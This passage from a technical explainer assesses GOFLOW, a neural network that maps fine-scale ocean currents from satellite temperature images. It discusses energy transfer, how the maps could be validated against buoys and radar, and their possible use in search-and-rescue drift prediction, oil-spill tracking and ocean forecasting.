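where ρ is the density of the water, *S* describes how the larger currents stretch and squeeze it, and τ measures the strength and direction of the smaller currents. A positive Π means that energy passes to smaller scales. If the small currents are equally strong in every direction, the formula reduces to

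Π = −ρδe

where *e* is their kinetic energy per kilogram. Convergence then makes Π positive. For convergence of 0.2*f* and small currents of 0.1 m/s, the transfer is about 90 microwatts per cubic metre.

GenLLC's reconstructions show this relationship in the seas around South Africa. At scales below about 10 km, energy passed mostly to smaller currents, especially where water converged. At 5 km, the strongest convergence zones transferred 16 times as much energy per unit area as the whole region. Srinivasan and Barkan, two of GOFLOW's developers, had linked this transfer to frontogenesis in a 2023 paper.

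At scales above 10 km, energy mostly passed from small currents to larger ones. At 20 km, areas with strain above 0.4*f* covered 7.5% of the sea but accounted for 25% of this transfer. In the quieter of the two regions, the transfer peaked at 3.5 microwatts per cubic metre in winter and spring, 40% more than in summer and autumn. Over the winter, that would add roughly 10 joules per cubic metre to the large eddies, enough to explain why their energy rose from 10 to 15 joules per cubic metre by summer. Some of the energy may instead have gone into deeper water, which surface maps cannot show.

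Martin and colleagues call divergence the hardest quantity to determine. They write that a recent method using only SST (they cite the 2025 preprint by Lenain's team) gave noisier divergence than GenLLC, with weaker positive divergence at anticyclonic fronts. This fits the effect of noise on skewness, and GOFLOW has no sea height data to improve its estimates.

But GenLLC's maps may be less noisy without being more accurate. They are 12-hour averages with few internal tides, so they should look cleaner even if some fronts are wrong. For a fair comparison, researchers would first average GOFLOW's maps over the same 12 hours, which would reduce the noise by a factor of about 3.5 if the hourly errors were independent. They would then compare both methods with currents measured in the same place. Nobody appears to have done this, and the published maps from the two methods cover different regions.

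### Could the asymmetries come from the simulation?

GOFLOW was trained on the LLC4320 ocean simulation, which contains thin cyclonic filaments and narrow convergence zones. If the network has learned to add both to every sharp temperature front, the statistics of its predicted currents would look right even if the predictions at a particular front were wrong.

Because of the spectral loss used in training, this is more of a concern for some statistics than for others. A power spectrum largely determines the average strength of vorticity and divergence combined, so training pushes that strength towards the simulation's value. The spectrum doesn't show whether strong vorticity is mostly cyclonic or anticyclonic, so the network must have learned any such preference from the individual examples or inferred it from the satellite images.

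As a first test, researchers could use only the two public data files to calculate the skewness of vorticity and divergence in the simulation, in GOFLOW's predictions for the simulation, and in its maps from the 2023 satellite images. If the satellite maps matched the simulation almost exactly in every season and region, much of the pattern would probably be coming from the network rather than from the images. A difference would be encouraging but not conclusive, because noise and cloud in the images could also cause one.

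Retraining would be more informative. *Codebase for training GOFLOW* includes the code, and the training data are available on request. A team could train one network on parts of the simulation with strong asymmetry and another on parts with little, then give both the same satellite images. If the two sets of maps had similar skewness, the images would determine the skewness. If each network reproduced the skewness of its own training data, the asymmetry in GOFLOW's published maps would be weak evidence about the real ocean.

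GenLLC has passed a comparable test, in which the team withheld the detailed satellite data. With all the data, its estimate of the energy transfer to larger scales was up to 70% higher than LLC4320's in the quieter region. A more detailed regional simulation agrees better with GenLLC's estimate. GenLLC was therefore not merely repeating its training data, although the two results cover different years, which may explain part of the difference. This does not show the same for GOFLOW, which uses a different kind of network and has less data to correct it.

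The 2023 ship measurements partly address the objection. A network that only drew typical eddies would often misplace them, and its small-scale currents would not match those along a ship's track. The reported agreement is evidence that GOFLOW does better than this for the main currents. Without published errors for small features, it is unclear down to what scale the agreement holds. Measurements from a single ship are also not enough to check most of the divergence or the combined pattern of vorticity, strain and divergence.

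The decisive experiment would measure currents at fronts chosen from GOFLOW's maps. Researchers would look for pairs of fronts that are equally sharp in the temperature images but have different convergence in GOFLOW's maps, strong at one and weak at the other. They would release a dense group of buoys at each front and track them for at least two days, long enough to distinguish lasting convergence from waves. Two or more ships sailing side by side would measure the currents below the surface.

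If the buoys converged only where GOFLOW predicted, the network would have to be using real information about the current, because the sharpness of the fronts could not explain the difference. If they converged equally at both fronts, its divergence maps would be unreliable even if their overall statistics were perfect. GOFLOW might also give nearly the same convergence to every front of the same shape. That would leave no suitable pairs to test, but it would also suggest that GOFLOW relies mainly on what it learned from the simulation.

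The team would need to repeat the experiment in several seasons, including on days when the real vorticity has little skewness. It would also have to release new buoys regularly, because buoys gather in convergence zones within hours and leave the surrounding water poorly sampled. The large buoy releases in the Gulf of Mexico cannot serve this purpose because both took place before GOES-16 entered service.

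Doppler radar could eventually extend the test to many more fronts. Chelton (2023), in *Estimation of Surface Current Divergence from Satellite Doppler Radar Scatterometer Measurements*, simulated a satellite that would measure currents across a strip 1,800 km wide. Each measurement would cover a spot about 5 km across, too large to resolve the narrowest fronts but small enough to check GOFLOW's broader convergence zones. This check would not use temperature or LLC4320.

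## Using the maps for drift prediction and ocean forecasts

The proposed uses for GOFLOW include search and rescue, tracking oil spills and marine debris, and improving weather and climate models. The University of Rhode Island writes that the method "could eventually be integrated" into weather forecasts and climate models, and Tel Aviv University expresses a similar hope for climate models. WorkBoat, a trade publication, also lists route planning for ships. None of these sources mentions a trial of GOFLOW for predicting the path of a drifting object or improving a forecast. The files in *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set* are for research and do not provide a live service.

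Rescue services already use measured current maps. According to Ocean Navigator, the US Coast Guard can guide its searches with near-real-time maps from coastal radar. GOFLOW could supply similar maps much farther offshore if its estimates of the currents are accurate enough and the sky is clear.

### How a drift prediction is made

A prediction starts from the place and time at which someone last saw the missing person or object. A program calculates the drift velocity,

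v_drift = v_current + v_wind + v_waves

and moves the object a short distance at that velocity. It then repeats the calculation with the current and wind at the new position.

Wind pushes different objects at different speeds. For a person in the water, *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (Angelis and Boukas, 2026) uses figures from field tests: 1.93% of the wind speed downwind and 0.51% sideways. In six hours, a 10 m/s wind moves a person 4.2 km downwind and up to 1.1 km to either side, while a 0.5 m/s current moves them 10.8 km.

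Waves also carry floating objects slowly forward. Many services include this drift in the wind term instead of calculating it separately. Angelis and Boukas ignore the push of waves on a person because the body is small.

None of these inputs is exact, so the program simulates many paths, each with a slightly different starting point, wind or current. *Optimizing Maritime Search and Rescue Planning via Genetic Algorithms* gives a typical number of 1,000–4,000. Rescuers search first where the simulated paths cluster, and they update the probabilities if they find nothing. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person is in a certain area, and a search there would find them 70% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that they are in that area is

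(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) = 31%

### How errors in the current add up

A constant error of 0.1 m/s in the current displaces the predicted position by 8.6 km in a day (0.1 m/s × 86,400 s). If the direction of the error is unknown, rescuers have to search a circle with that radius, or about 235 square km. An error of 0.2 m/s doubles the radius to 17.3 km and quadruples the area to about 940 square km.

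Real errors vary as the object moves and the sea changes, so they partly cancel out. The table shows the effect of an error that stays at 0.1 m/s but changes direction at random.

| Change of direction | Typical displacement after a day | Area of a circle with that radius |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.6 km | 235 km² |
| Every 6 hours | 4.3 km | 59 km² |
| Every hour | 1.8 km | 10 km² |

In the last two cases, the displacement is a root-mean-square value, so rescuers would need to search a circle with a somewhat larger radius to be reasonably sure of finding the person.

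Errors can also grow, because strain pulls neighbouring patches of water apart. At 38°N, with a steady strain of 0.5*f*, two objects 1 km apart along the direction of stretching would be 7 km apart after a day. A small error in the starting position can then matter as much as an error in the current. However, few objects would stay in such strong strain for a whole day.

Tests with real buoys show roughly how much the errors cancel. *Drift Field Net* reports such tests for the eastern North Pacific in 2024, including results for Mercator, an operational ocean forecast. Mercator's currents were typically wrong by 0.16 m/s on the first day of the forecast and 0.18 m/s on the seventh. Constant errors of that size would put a buoy's predicted position off by 97–109 km after a week, but the actual error averaged 80 km. The errors therefore cancelled only a little, perhaps because many came from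 misplaced large eddies, which change slowly.

In a drift prediction, GOFLOW errors caused by random sensor noise would largely cancel over a day. But if the network consistently underestimated a current's speed, the error in the predicted position would keep growing.

### How much the choice of data matters

In *Simple data fusion from several ocean and atmosphere hindcast models*, Rabault, Dagestad and Hope (2026) tested whether combining data sources improves drift predictions. They used the paths of 173 North Atlantic buoys that reached only about 10 cm below the surface. They compared the standard method, which added 3% of the wind speed to Mercator's current, with a linear regression that gave each of several current and wind products its own weight. They fitted the weights to 161 buoys and tested them on the other 12.

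The regression reduced the average position error after one hour from 874 m to 659 m, equivalent to a drop in velocity error from 0.24 to 0.18 m/s. For two-day paths, it raised the average skill score from 0.44 to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A neural network using the same data did no better.

Part of the improvement may come from a better wind factor. In one version, the regression used about 1.4% of the wind speed instead of 3%, a difference of 0.16 m/s in a wind of 10 m/s. Combining products also helped, since the regression with all of them beat those with fewer. The test set is small, because the 10,000 path segments the team scored came from the same 12 buoys and must overlap heavily.

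The same approach would be an easy way to test GOFLOW. The buoy data cover March 2021 to March 2022, when GOES-16 was already in service, and *Codebase for training GOFLOW* includes the trained network. Researchers could make GOFLOW maps for the clear hours, add them to the regression and see whether the errors fell. The depth mismatch would be small because these buoys float very near the surface.

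In *Impact of geophysical fields on Deep Learning-based Lagrangian drift simulations*, Botvynko, Granero-Belinchon and colleagues (2026) tested different inputs to DriftNet, a neural network that predicts paths directly. They used real nine-day buoy paths from 1992 to 2020 and set aside a random 10% for testing. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual positions on the ninth day.

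| Input data | Gulf Stream | North East Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Currents from an ocean model | 118 km | 62 km |
| Currents and sea surface height | 122 km | 60 km |
| Currents and SST | 103 km | 64 km |
| Currents and wind | 136 km | 63 km |
| Currents and an estimate of the wind-driven current | 117 km | 64 km |

Adding temperature reduced the error in the Gulf Stream by 15 km. This is encouraging for GOFLOW because it suggests that temperature maps contain information about the currents there that the ocean model did not capture. But DriftNet used daily maps, so the result provides little evidence about the value of hourly images.

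The benefit of temperature is also uncertain. In a separate test on a simulated Gulf Stream, adding temperature increased the error from 155 to 169 km. Botvynko and colleagues suggest that the patterns in temperature and current may not have lined up, or that the network had memorized its training data. In the test with real buoys, adding wind increased the error by 18 km, although a well-trained network should ignore an unhelpful input. Differences of 15–20 km may therefore be partly due to chance differences in how well each version trained.

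Drift Field Net, a neural network described in a paper of the same name, uses 12 days of satellite data on sea height, temperature and wind to predict currents for the next seven days. Its developers trained it on data up to 2022 and tested it on buoy data from 2024.

| Method | Average position error after 7 days |
|---|---|
| Assuming the buoy does not move | 81 km |
| Mercator forecast | 80 km |
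| Drift Field Net, trained on currents | 70 km |
| Drift Field Net, also trained on buoy paths | 61 km |

The operational forecast was hardly better than assuming that the buoys stayed where they were, because predicting a strong current in the wrong direction can produce a larger error than predicting no current. Training on buoy paths made the predictions more accurate but also weakened and smoothed the predicted currents. GOFLOW's sharp maps could therefore predict individual paths less accurately than blurred maps, unless the small eddies are in the right places.

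Some evidence suggests that frequent data on currents help in real rescues. In *Hindcasting of Search and Rescue Cases using the Trajectory Model*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2020) re-ran drift predictions for past cases around Korea. The predictions were relatively accurate with a 300 m grid near the coast and with hourly currents offshore.

### What a map of the present can and cannot do

GOFLOW maps the currents at the middle hour of its three images, so each map is at least an hour old when it is ready and becomes less accurate as the currents change. Judging by the simulated ocean southwest of Africa, even a perfect map would be wrong by roughly 0.1 m/s or more after six hours.

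A rescue service needs forecasts of currents and wind for the hours ahead, as well as information about the missing object and where it was last seen. It also needs another source of current data when clouds hide the sea. GOFLOW could help rescuers choose between forecasts. If one model places an eddy where the latest map shows one and another model does not, rescuers have good reason to trust the first more.

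A single map can be useful for a few hours, even without a forecast. Serra, Sathe and colleagues (2020), in *Search and rescue at sea aided by hidden flow structures*, used current maps to find lines on the sea surface where floating objects gather, which rescuers could search first. In a 2014 experiment off Massachusetts, they calculated the lines from coastal radar data and compared them with the positions of 68 buoys. The buoys' average distance from the nearest line fell from 1.7 km to 0.55 km in two hours.

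The rate of attraction depends on both divergence and strain:

s = (δ − σ)/2

A negative value means objects move towards the line. This can happen even where the water is spreading out overall, as long as strain is greater than divergence. One of the lines in 2014 was in such a place. The method should suit GOFLOW fairly well, because GOFLOW probably estimates strain more reliably than divergence.

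However, the attraction may be much slower at the scales GOFLOW can resolve. With no divergence and a strain of 0.5*f* at 38°N, an object's distance from the line halves in about 8.6 hours. In the 2014 experiment, the distance halved about every 75 minutes. A line that takes most of a day to gather objects may move or disappear first, so rescuers would need new maps throughout the search.

### Oil spills and marine debris

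Oil spill models use the same basic inputs as search and rescue models. MOTHY, which Météo-France developed for oil slicks and floating containers, calculates wind-driven and tidal currents and adds large-scale currents from an ocean forecast. *Predicting the drift of small cetaceans stranded along the Atlantic coast* used daily large-scale currents on a grid of about 9 km. GOFLOW's maps have finer detail, but they probably already include some of the wind-driven and tidal current, so simply adding them to the currents MOTHY calculates would count that part twice.

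Marine debris can drift for months or years, and over such long periods accurate average currents and winds matter more than hourly detail. *Long-Range Transport of Oil by Marine Plastic Debris* describes a search for the source of oiled debris. The search used 10,000 virtual particles, daily currents on an 8 km grid and a wind drift of 2%.

Drift Field Net's developers also tested how well its currents reproduce the Great Pacific Garbage Patch. They spread 50,000 virtual particles evenly over the eastern North Pacific and let them drift for three years. The particles gathered in roughly the same region where ship cameras had recorded the most plastic. This suggests that the large-scale currents were realistic, but it does not test the small ones. GOFLOW could be more useful for directing cleanup ships to the narrow strips where debris gathers on a particular day.

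### Feeding the maps into a forecast

Forecasters combine measurements with a model's estimate through data assimilation, which weights each according to its uncertainty. Suppose a model's current has an error of 0.2 m/s and GOFLOW's has an independent error of 0.1 m/s. The best combination gives GOFLOW a weight of 0.8. But if GOFLOW's error is really 0.3 m/s, the same weight produces a combined error of

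√[(0.2 × 0.2)² + (0.8 × 0.3)²] = 0.24 m/s

which is worse than using the model alone. With the correct weight of 0.31, the error would be 0.17 m/s, so even a fairly inaccurate map can help if forecasters know how inaccurate it is. They also need to know how its errors are related. A hundred neighbouring pixels with the same error are worth little more than one, and many forecast models already use satellite temperatures, so their errors may not be independent of GOFLOW's.

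The maps would have to arrive within hours, every day, with missing areas clearly marked. The forecast model would also need a grid fine enough to represent the small eddies and fronts, because a coarser grid would average them out.

AI forecasting systems are beginning to include surface currents, but on coarse grids. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has developed a prototype, AIFS Marine, that predicts the atmosphere, waves, sea ice and surface ocean with a single neural network. Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, list the eastward and northward surface currents among its variables. The network predicts conditions six hours ahead from two earlier states, then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. According to ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into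 the AIFS* (2026), the operational version, AIFS v2, includes waves and land, but the surface ocean is part of newer research.

AIFS Marine was trained on currents from a reconstruction of the past ocean with a grid of about 25 km. A physical model calculated those currents, using measurements of temperature, salinity, sea height and sea ice. Off the American coast, one grid cell covers about 100 GOES-East pixels. The opposite currents on the two sides of an eddy 15 km across would largely cancel in the cell's average, so most of the detail in GOFLOW maps would be lost if they were added to the present system.

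Missing data would be another problem. AIFS Marine can handle missing ocean values over land, which is always in the same place, but gaps under moving clouds would change with every map. Forecasters would have to fill these gaps before using the maps in this way.

For most of the marine variables tested, AIFS Marine's forecasts were about as accurate as those ECMWF's physics-based systems made for one day less ahead. The main exception was sea surface height, which AIFS Marine increasingly underestimated. The main surface-ocean scores are for temperature and height, so they do not measure how well the system predicts currents.

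Adding the ocean improved weather forecasts of air temperature near the surface in the tropics but made forecasts of surface winds less accurate. Hahner and colleagues think that inconsistencies between the atmospheric and ocean training data may be partly to blame. They also suggest that the version without an ocean had already learned much of the ocean's influence from the atmospheric data. More detailed current maps may therefore do little for weather forecasts a few days ahead, even if they improve ocean forecasts.

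GOFLOW maps could also help test climate models. Most of these models have grids too coarse for submesoscale currents and use simplified formulas to represent their effects. Researchers could check those formulas against several years of maps, for example by comparing how the strength of fronts changes with the seasons. The maps would not have to be delivered quickly, and the position of an eddy on a particular afternoon would matter little, since climate models simulate decades. But researchers would have to correct the averages for the times when clouds hid the sea.
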